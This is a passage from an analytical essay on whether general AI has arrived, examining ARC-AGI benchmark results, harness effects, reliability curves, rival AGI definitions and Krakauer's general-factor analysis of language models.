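The first step in the argument is to choose a standard for general intelligence. The chosen standard is defensible, but less demanding than the charter's. Someone who prefers the charter's standard can accept the rest of the argument and still deny that AGI has arrived.

Passing one test can be good evidence of a person's other abilities because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who passes a hard medical exam can almost certainly read a map and remember what they did yesterday. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded that this inference fails for a model trained to pass the exam. Supporters therefore need tests from many kinds of work, on tasks that the developer did not train the model for, such as newly posted LeetCode problems.

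Chen and his colleagues are right that no individual can do everything, but what individuals lack varies. One person knows no chemistry and another can't draw, while nearly all adults can learn a job over several weeks, keep track of what they have finished, and notice when a task is beyond them. The fourth step holds if the models' gaps are like not knowing chemistry, but it is doubtful if the models lack abilities that nearly everyone has, because the imperfection of individual humans doesn't excuse those gaps.

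Memory is a good example because the situation has changed. GPT-4 had none beyond the current conversation. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes during a long programming job and search its earlier work. Whether that amounts to learning from experience or only to looking up stored notes depends on how well Astra does in the third week of a job compared with the first, which none of the launch scores measures. Toby Walsh also challenged the fourth step when he replied to Brockman that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. If he is right about even a moderately long list of such things, the argument fails at that step, however well Astra does at mathematics.

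## The view that language models are not general

Critics deny that language models are general for different reasons. Some think that companies have trained the models to pass tests, others that the models make too many mistakes, and a few that no machine could ever be general. Answering each objection requires different evidence. A lower error rate would answer the complaint about mistakes, but not a mathematical argument that general machines are impossible.

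### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet objects that a developer can increase a model's skill by adding training data. According to The Decoder, he said in 2024 that language models apply memorised patterns, which works well "until you introduce any amount of novelty".

In his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition takes account of three quantities:

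- *Priors* are what the system already has built in before it starts on a task.
- *Experience* is the practice or data it gets on the task.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the situations it must handle differ from those it practised on.

The full formula is long, but each task contributes roughly

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the formula averages this over all the tasks in the scope, with more weight on the more valuable skills. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game with a difficulty of 10, in arbitrary units, and both start with priors of 2. The program that needed 3 units of practice scores 10 ÷ 5 = 2, and the one that needed 98 scores 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1. They play equally well, but by this definition one is twenty times as intelligent as the other.

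Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real system, because it measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce that information, and no general method can find that length. Chollet therefore built a test meant to approximate the formula.

### An ARC puzzle

Chollet introduced the test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in the same paper. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on its successor, calls the original ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, and then a new input for which the solver must produce the output. Here is one of the example pairs from a puzzle in the public training set, with # for a coloured square and a dot for a black one:

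```
# . #      # . # . . . # . #
. . .      . . . . . . . . .
. # .      . # . . . . . # .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . # . # . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . # . . . .
```

The output is three times as wide and as tall, so a natural first guess is that it is the input magnified. But magnifying would turn each coloured square into a solid block. Instead, each coloured square has become a small copy of the whole input, and each black square an empty block. Applying that rule to the test input gives the answer:

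```
# . #      # . # . . . # . #
# . #      # . # . . . # . #
# # .      # # . . . . # # .
           # . # . . . # . #
           # . # . . . # . #
           # # . . . . # # .
           # . # # . # . . .
           # . # # . # . . .
           # # . # # . . . .
```

The puzzle requires no language or facts, only some basic ideas about shapes and copying. Other puzzles have different rules, so solving this one helps little with the next. This keeps both priors and experience small, at least for a person.

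### o3 and ARC-AGI-2

Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the foundation that now runs the tests. Language models scored poorly for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024.

In December 2024 ARC Prize worked with OpenAI to test o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It scored 75.7% at a cost of about $20 a puzzle, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing. At the same rate, the higher score would have cost about $3,400 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. ARC Prize later raised its estimates of o3's costs roughly tenfold. OpenAI had also trained o3 on part of the public puzzle set. The rules allowed this because the set exists for practice, but Chollet's formula counts practice against a system.

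Chollet accepted that o3, unlike earlier language models, could adapt to new tasks. But he said it was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He said people would know AGI had arrived when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. The organisers tested over 400 people in San Diego and kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. AI Engineer notes that each puzzle was therefore solvable by some people, though not necessarily by every participant. The reasoning models of the time scored below 4%. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 competition, whose entries are open source and can run offline.

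Some of this success came from systems built for the test. The company Poetiq wrote software that made a language model write a program for each puzzle, run it and fix its errors. An observer objected that the approach might not transfer to real applications, repeating Chollet's complaint of 2019, this time about results on his own benchmark. Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the system behind it was general (The Decoder describes the exchange).

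### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. A system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but no rules and no stated goal, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The system has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use to test commercial models, and 55 private ones for the competition.

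*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper, explains the scoring. For each level that a system completes, its score is

(human actions ÷ its own actions)²

up to a maximum of 115%. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it gets 1%. If it takes 20, it gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is an average over all the games. A low score can therefore come from slow play as well as from failure.

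ARC Prize (2026) launched the test with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure reflects the baseline, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Squaring accounts for part of this gap, because a player who takes 50% more actions than the baseline gets only 44% for the level.

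AI scores then rose faster than on either earlier version:

| Model, in order of release | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

### Why Astra has two scores

The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action. The model keeps a record of its moves and any brief notes it wrote, but once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the oldest part is lost. The provider adapter keeps the reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the history when it gets too long. OpenAI found that with these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much.

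Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the standard harness with it set to the maximum. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

The standard harness is the right one for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and the 62.7% Astra scored on the same harness, which is still a huge jump.

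The adapter score, though, seems a better measure of how general Astra is. A person playing under the standard harness would lose their train of thought after every move and start again from a few notes, which the human testers did not have to do. The adapter also contains nothing about ARC's games, and OpenAI's ordinary products use the same features. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, but that is a strange condition to place on a machine if no human had to meet it.

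Other harnesses contribute more of the solution. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by putting it in an agent system. Zeng and colleagues' Schema harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. It reached about 99% on the public games without any change to the models. Part of the credit belongs to the people who worked out how to approach such games, as it did with GPS and the Tower of Hanoi.

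### Astra against human players

About 500 members of the public provided the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3. On 96% of levels, Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the median player who completed the level, and it used 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even once they could finish the games, and it acknowledges that Astra's results disproved this. However, Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, whereas the testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

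These results refute the simple version of Chollet's objection, that a language model cannot quickly learn something unfamiliar, but they do not settle the full version. Astra cannot have memorised the games, because they are hidden. However, its score counts only the moves it made in each game and leaves out any practice on similar games during training. Chollet's 2019 formula includes such practice in the denominator, so more practice lowers the measured intelligence.

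### Whether a new version moves the standard

ARC's makers have now replaced their test twice, each time either after machines did well on it or shortly before, and Faisal reports that they plan ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. The dates mostly support the makers against any charge of moving the goalposts. ARC Prize admitted in its review of its 2024 competition that brute-force methods could solve many of the original puzzles, and said that it had been working on a replacement since the summer, months before o3's result. It also said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

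All three versions apply the standard in Chollet's remark about tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Failing such a test is evidence against generality, but passing it only removes that evidence. When the team previewed ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, it wrote of the difference between people and machines, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI" (The Decoder). This does not imply that AGI has arrived once a particular gap closes.

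Still, critics who can always write another test need to say what would prove them wrong. Under Chollet's standard, the test makers must concede when they can no longer find tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than a year and a half, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. The makers could go wrong with ARC-AGI-4, which is supposed to require genuinely new ideas, because most people do not find that easy. The new test refines the standard if ordinary testers can do its tasks. Otherwise, it replaces the standard with a harder one.

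### Uneven ability

ARC-AGI-3 covers only part of what people can do. Toby Walsh told Information Age that it measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. ARC Prize also says that its games are narrow. Unlike most of life, they have fixed rules and definite endings.

According to Huxiu's summary of DeepMind's 2026 assessment, current models do better than most people at mathematics, factual memory and recognising patterns, but worse at learning from new experience, keeping track of a long conversation and reading social situations. Nearly every adult can do these last three things, so the unevenness of human abilities does not excuse the models' gaps.

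Huxiu also mentions a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran alone. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave carelessly and lost $62,000 in the first four months. This is one case, not an experiment, and many people also lose money on shops, but few human managers would need to be reminded to pay the rent. The objection that models' abilities are uneven still holds, though there are fewer examples with each new model.

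### Reliability and task length

METR, an independent evaluator, measures reliability by timing skilled people on a range of tasks and then giving the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long a task takes a person. According to Huxiu, Astra has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person 12 hours and an 80% chance on tasks that take 70 minutes.

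The drop from 12 hours to 70 minutes implies a very gradual curve. On the usual assumption that it is logistic in the logarithm of task length, the two figures fix it:

odds of success = (12 hours ÷ task length)^0.6

| Chance of success | Task length for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | about 18 minutes |
| 99% | about 20 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the exact figure in the last is unreliable because a few badly written tasks would be enough to distort it. The overall pattern still matters for judging generality. Astra can do jobs that take a person a day and a half if succeeding half the time is enough, but only much shorter jobs if it must hardly ever fail.

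Small failure rates also compound over the steps of a job. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes a ten-step job only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If it can recognise a failed step and try once more with the same chance of success, it completes each step 96% of the time and the whole job 66% of the time, the same as a model that cannot retry but fails at only 4% of steps.

Astra is better at this than its predecessor, though not yet good. TNW reports that its hallucination rate on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis was 51%, down from the older model's 92%. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, the older model spent 13 minutes building a website for someone changing careers. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter.

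The objection that language models are unreliable is a good one, and it is the easiest objection to settle by measurement. Human experts also fail at long tasks, so it is unfair to demand perfection.

### Learning after deployment

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Astra can learn a game's rules while playing it, and it invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". But Huxiu points out that it does not keep the shorthand afterwards. A person who had played fifty of these games would use some of what they had learned in the next one.

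Defenders can cite the paper that won first prize in ARC's 2026 competition. In it, Alexis Fox and co-authors gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code. Companies also retrain their models every few months, but retraining improves the next model for everyone, which is different from one assistant getting better at a particular job.

Henry Molaison's medical case bears on how much this matters. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form hardly any lasting new memories of facts or events, yet he remained intelligent and could hold a conversation. Nobody concluded that he had lost his general intelligence. But he couldn't have learned a new profession, which definitions of AGI that refer to work or to acquiring skills require. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

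This objection holds against most models now in use. One test would be to let a model play fifty ARC games in a row, with any form of memory, and see whether it plays the last ten better than a copy that starts fresh.

### Originality and the proofs of 2026

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's proposed computer, the Analytical Engine, had no pretensions to originate anything. Ben Goertzel makes a milder complaint in Musser's article, that Astra lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, but faster.

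This objection has been weakest in mathematics. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, then deleted the post when it emerged that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Ten months later, Huxiu reports, OpenAI announced solutions to ten other open problems, one dating from 1999, and published proofs that a computer can check. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. An internal OpenAI model then produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move under an outside force. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

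Combining existing proofs could not have produced these results, since generations of mathematicians had looked for them. The claim that language models can only repeat or rearrange what people have already worked out is no longer tenable in mathematics, unless those words are defined so broadly that they also cover everything human mathematicians do.

AGI Society notes that a model stronger than Astra produced the Navier–Stokes proof, while Astra helped to formalise and check it, so the proof is evidence about the stronger model rather than Astra. People had also already stated the problems precisely. ARC's organisers call the remaining difficulty the "invention gap", meaning that a machine might answer every well-posed question and still not come up with a new one worth asking. That may be true, but hardly any people have founded a branch of mathematics either, so a lack of originality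 on that scale is a poor reason to deny that a machine is general, though it is a reason to deny that it is a genius.

### Economy of learning

Joscha Bach objects to how much text language models need for training. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us" and would learn and reason better. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion word pieces, roughly 100,000 times as much.

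Evolution gave children a head start that a new network lacks, but this probably does not explain the whole gap, because the human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte. Bach is right that present methods are wasteful.

It is less clear that inefficiency counts against generality. Some of the most efficient systems on ARC are very narrow. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a solver with no neural network, which got 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. Neither system could do an unrelated task such as writing a letter. Efficiency matters to generality mainly where data are scarce, as in a trade with no manuals or a disease with a dozen known patients. A system that needs a million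 examples will fail there unless its earlier training carries over.

### Mitchell on measurement

Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She regards AI as an "alien intelligence" and recommends borrowing the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, which also cannot simply be asked how they think.

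The cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic. He tapped out answers with his hoof and was usually right. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans started to fail. He had been watching for the slight change in posture that people made when he reached the right number.

Language models may also use cues that the testers did not intend. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) recounts that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, in February 2026. An audit found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which could inflate their scores. The audit also examined 138 problems that a strong model had not consistently solved and found material flaws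 in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct programs and so could make scores too low.

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) suggests a control for ARC that resembles Pfungst's. Testers would alter a puzzle in ways that either preserve its rule or change it, and check whether the solver's behaviour changes only when the rule does. In the puzzle above, recolouring the squares should change only the colours in the answer. If the examples showed solid blocks instead of small copies, the answer should change completely.

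Mitchell's criticism still applies to most published scores. It applies much less to machine-checked proofs, because a proof is valid whatever cues the model used to find it. But a valid proof doesn't show whether the same model can be trusted with everyday tasks such as paying the rent.

### Marcus's record

Gary Marcus's record as a critic is mixed. In 2020 he and Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's mistakes. In one, the model wrote that a person who drank cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it was now dead. Later models handle such examples easily. In March 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", a year before GPT-4 was released.

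His predictions about general weaknesses have been more accurate than those about individual examples. He said models would keep confidently stating falsehoods as they grew, and they have, although less often. His doubts about relying on scale alone have also held up, since companies added other kinds of training and tools for running programs.

Marcus has long wanted systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols. Harnesses in which models write programs seem to support that approach, but Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without being able to run code. It wrote symbols in its notes that nobody had built in. When Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Marcus pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed. This was a better answer than another list of mistakes because a machine could prove him wrong.

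### The argument that machine generality is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think that no machine will ever be generally intelligent, however well it scores on tests. Their argument depends on ergodicity, the property a process has when the average over many cases matches the average of a single case over a long time.

They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of many gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss multiply a gambler's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If everyone starts with $100, the average after twenty rounds is about $265, while a gambler with ten wins and ten losses has about $35.

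From this they argue roughly as follows:

1. A trained model is reliable only if the situations it meets come from the same distribution as its training data.
2. Human beings and their surroundings are complex, non-ergodic systems, so new situations keep coming from a different distribution.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system, and computers can only run mathematical models.
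4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith do not believe in anything non-physical. They grant that a computer might simulate a brain given the equations and the starting state, but this would require measuring about 10²⁶ particles. They also correctly answer a popular reply, which cites the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

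The argument's weak point is that it treats the lack of a guarantee as proof of failure. Statistical theory does not guarantee that a model will cope when the distribution changes, but it does not rule that out. A machine also does not have to simulate a brain to do what people do. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. The brain presumably does this without an exact model of the world, so an approximate model might be enough for a machine too. Dreyfus made a similar leap in 1965, when he inferred a limit on digital computers from the failure of the methods he had examined.

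Landgrebe and Smith make one testable prediction, that machines will fail on material unlike anything in their training data. Astra's results on hidden games and the new proofs count against it, and they discuss neither. They could answer that games with fixed rules are not open-ended enough, which ARC Prize would partly accept. But they could say the same after any success, because there is always a more open-ended environment that the machine has not yet faced. No test result could refute a claim about every possible machine if its defenders always answer this way. The failures of current models don't support the claim either, as Landgrebe and Smith concede when they write that it would be a mistake to treat flawed benchmarks as vindicating their thesis.

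## The view that evidence alone cannot settle the question

Some people think no number of test results will settle whether machines are generally intelligent. Brockman and ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, both accept that Astra scored 99.9% on it with the provider adapter. Brockman took the score as support for his claim that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize called it a major milestone, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Running the games again would not resolve their disagreement. Rebecca Johnson, who disputed Brockman's claim alongside Toby Walsh, told Information Age that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She thinks nobody has a stable enough definition of AGI to judge Astra by.

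Aguilera Briones develops this position furthest, arguing that the best-known definitions of AGI measure different quantities. Similarly, two people might disagree about whether Canada or Bangladesh is bigger, since Canada has more than sixty times the area but about a quarter of the population. More accurate figures won't help them until they decide whether "bigger" refers to area or population.

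### What each definition counts

OpenAI's charter requires the systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company's agreement with Microsoft at one point used profit instead. To apply the charter, someone has to decide which work to include, which workers to compare the machine with, and at what cost and under how much supervision. If nursing and bricklaying count, a model without a body will struggle, however well it does office work. Aguilera Briones adds that economic value is not a mental ability. A machine can displace a worker because it is cheap, or match human thinking at something nobody pays for.

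DeepMind's Levels of AGI (2023) rates systems by breadth and performance, and grades autonomy separately, but it did not specify which tests to use. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues proposed a testing procedure. Testers would measure ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, using tasks the system had not seen. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, and report the percentage of those adults the system outperformed on each faculty.

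The 2023 scheme instead compared systems with skilled adults. A model could know more law than the median school-leaver but less than the median lawyer, so even two papers from the same laboratory could lead to different conclusions about the same system.

Chollet's definition counts how efficiently a system learns tasks it was not prepared for.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count the abilities that psychologists test in people. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from about a century of test results. Each of ten abilities is worth ten points:

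| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Many of the questions are easy for a person, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete (general knowledge) or what was on a grocery list from an earlier conversation (memory storage). Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical skills and specialised job knowledge, so a system could meet their definition without meeting OpenAI's.

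The scale stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score. The total also hides gaps, since a system that could not store any new memories could still score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore reserve the name AGI for 100%. But a score of 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, because the missing points may be much harder to get than the others.

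### Aguilera Briones's framework

Aguilera Briones does not ask which definition is true, but which would be fit to settle a public dispute. The framework rates each one low, partial or high on five questions:

1. Could competent people run the test and agree on the result?
2. Does the definition require breadth, or can the claimant choose favourable tasks?
3. Does it say whether the system must act autonomously?
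4. Does it say exactly whom or what to compare the system with?
5. Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the result, who certifies that a system has passed and who may change the rules. The audit gives no score, because a company with a stake in the result may still write a good definition.

The definitions based on human abilities and on learning efficiency did best, with three high ratings and two partial ones each. The charter got five partial ratings. A performance definition, under which a system is AGI if it matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, did worst. It got one partial rating and four low ones, mainly because it doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

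The paper then considers a typical claim that today's models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks this claim against each definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The evidence supported the claim only under the performance definition, and only for someone who accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough.

The phrase "a well-educated adult" can set two very different standards. On the performance definition, a model has to beat this person at enough of the chosen tasks. On Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, it has to match the person at everything on the list. GPT-5 was better at mathematics than most educated adults but, unlike nearly all of them, could not remember what it had talked about the day before. The same model therefore passes or fails depending on the definition. A claim that general intelligence has arrived gains credibility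 from the stricter standard if it mentions educated adults without saying which comparison it uses.

The ratings deserve less weight. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the questions and did all the scoring alone, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether a second person would give the same marks. Aguilera Briones also assembled the performance definition from several common phrasings, and no one had proposed it in that form. Critics who write the opposing side's definition themselves can easily find fault with it. The 2026 *Nature* commentary's definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, at least requires breadth and would probably have scored better on the second question.

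### The same exercise for Astra

Aguilera Briones's evidence predates GPT-6 Astra. The table below repeats the exercise with the results that are available for it.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on 2024–25 models | Evidence on Astra | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4; 96.0% on GPQA Diamond | Yes, on the same condition |
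| Economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Undecided | 41.4% on AutomationBench; no launch score on OpenAI's own test of such work | Unmeasured |
| Breadth and performance (DeepMind) | "Emerging" only | No full profile of the ten faculties | Unmeasured |
| Ten human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No; GPT-5 scored 57% | No published score | Unmeasured |
| Efficiency in learning new tasks (Chollet) | No; the best 2025 competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 | Fewer actions than the median player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, with the provider adapter | Yes for these games; unmeasured for most other skills |

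The last row has changed the most. Under that row's definition, the answer in 2025 was a clear no, but a year later Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did. Evidence can therefore change a verdict quickly when the definition stays fixed. ARC Prize can still deny that Astra is AGI, because its definition covers any skill a human can acquire and the games test only a small sample of those skills.

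The gap in the charter's row is surprising because the charter is OpenAI's own. The company has a benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials did not include it. A low score might explain the omission, or the benchmark might have become too easy.

The Remote Labor Index gives an outside estimate for models that preceded Astra. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that AI agents receive real freelance projects in fields like architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index contains 240 projects worth $144,000. Within eight months, the share on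 which the best system did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5% to 16.1%. Claude Fable 5 achieved the higher figure, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed 6.3%. Astra would have to more than triple the best of these results to do "most" of even this sample, which leaves out every job that someone has to do in person.

Some of the tests needed to apply DeepMind's definition hardly exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available benchmarks for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). They also warn that many of the good benchmarks are public, so models may have been trained on the answers.

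Hendrycks and colleagues' definition looks the most precise, but it leaves unclear whether Astra's notes should count as memory. If OpenAI extended its note-keeping feature from programming to ordinary conversations, Astra could easily find last week's grocery list. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the underlying ability, and are wary of tasks that a system can solve through "compensatory strategies". If notes are such a strategy, Astra cannot score above 90%, but if they aren't, the zero that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both received may be fairly easy to raise.

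Gary Marcus is one of the 33 people who signed that definition, but he answered Jensen Huang's announcement with the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of moving the goalposts, because several of the tasks seem to require more than human-level ability. The charge doesn't fit the dates, since he and Brundage published their list at the end of 2024, before the definition and long before Astra. But he now has two standards, and a machine could meet one years before the other.

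### "General" as psychologists use it

Psychologists have used the word "general" in a statistical sense since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He suggested that a single factor, which he called *g* for general intelligence, explained this. A common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's test scores.

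In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for the same pattern in language models, treating the models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

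The method, principal component analysis, has four steps:

1. Rescale the scores so that every benchmark has the same average and the same spread.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of benchmarks. It is 1 if scores on the two rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.
3. Find the weighted total of the benchmarks on which the models differ most, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This total is the common factor.
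4. Divide the variance of that total by the number of benchmarks. The result is the share of all the differences between models that the common factor accounts for.

For the 19 models, the variance of the weighted total was 4.50 and there were five benchmarks, so the share was 4.50 ÷ 5 = 90%. By this measure, language models have a much stronger general factor than people.

Krakauer then split the models by release date, using four benchmarks because fewer models had results on the fifth:

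| Released | Models | Average correlation | Share of the common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last two columns are closely related. If every pair of *K* benchmarks had the same correlation *r*, the share would be

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) ÷ *K*

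With four benchmarks and a correlation of 0.90, this gives 3.7 ÷ 4 = 92.5%, very close to the figure in the second row.

According to Krakauer, companies had all been training larger networks on more text, which improved everything together. The fall came when some began to build models that reason at length or rely on tools, which made progress less uniform.

The drop to 64% is very weak evidence for this, because it comes from four models. Krakauer calls it descriptive. To see how large a common factor can appear by chance, he shuffled the scores on each benchmark, which removed any real connection between the benchmarks. With seven models, about one shuffle in twenty still produced a share of 64% or more. With four, chance would produce shares that large more often, so the last row is compatible with a strong common factor or with none.

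He has better evidence for a smaller fall. On all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% among seven models from 2023 and early 2024 to 77% among seven models from later in 2024. The overall figure of 90% also falls to 77% once he corrects for the tendency of newer models to be better at everything. Krakauer cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which found 66% among 591 models.

Even the smaller fall may not mean that models were specialising. When most models score above 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are small and partly noise, which lowers correlations. By late 2024 this was a problem for the easier benchmarks.

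One of Krakauer's conclusions, that models gain one ability at the expense of another, looks mistaken. He based it on finding that, after he removed the common factor from scores on five benchmarks, the correlations between the remaining scores averaged −0.24. But all five benchmarks contribute almost equally to that factor, so removing it forces each model's five remaining scores to add up to nearly zero. This makes the average correlation about −1/4 even if there is no real trade-off.

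More basically, this analysis can't settle the dispute over AGI because the common factor describes a group of models, not any one of them. Suppose three models score 1%, 2% and 3% on arithmetic and 2%, 4% and 6% on history. The common factor accounts for 100% of the differences, but all three models do badly in both subjects. If one of them became brilliant at history and stayed the same at arithmetic, the factor's share would fall even though that model could now do more. Krakauer would rather map the many dimensions of ability than ask about one general intelligence. That is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the fall in the common factor.

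### Essentially contested concepts

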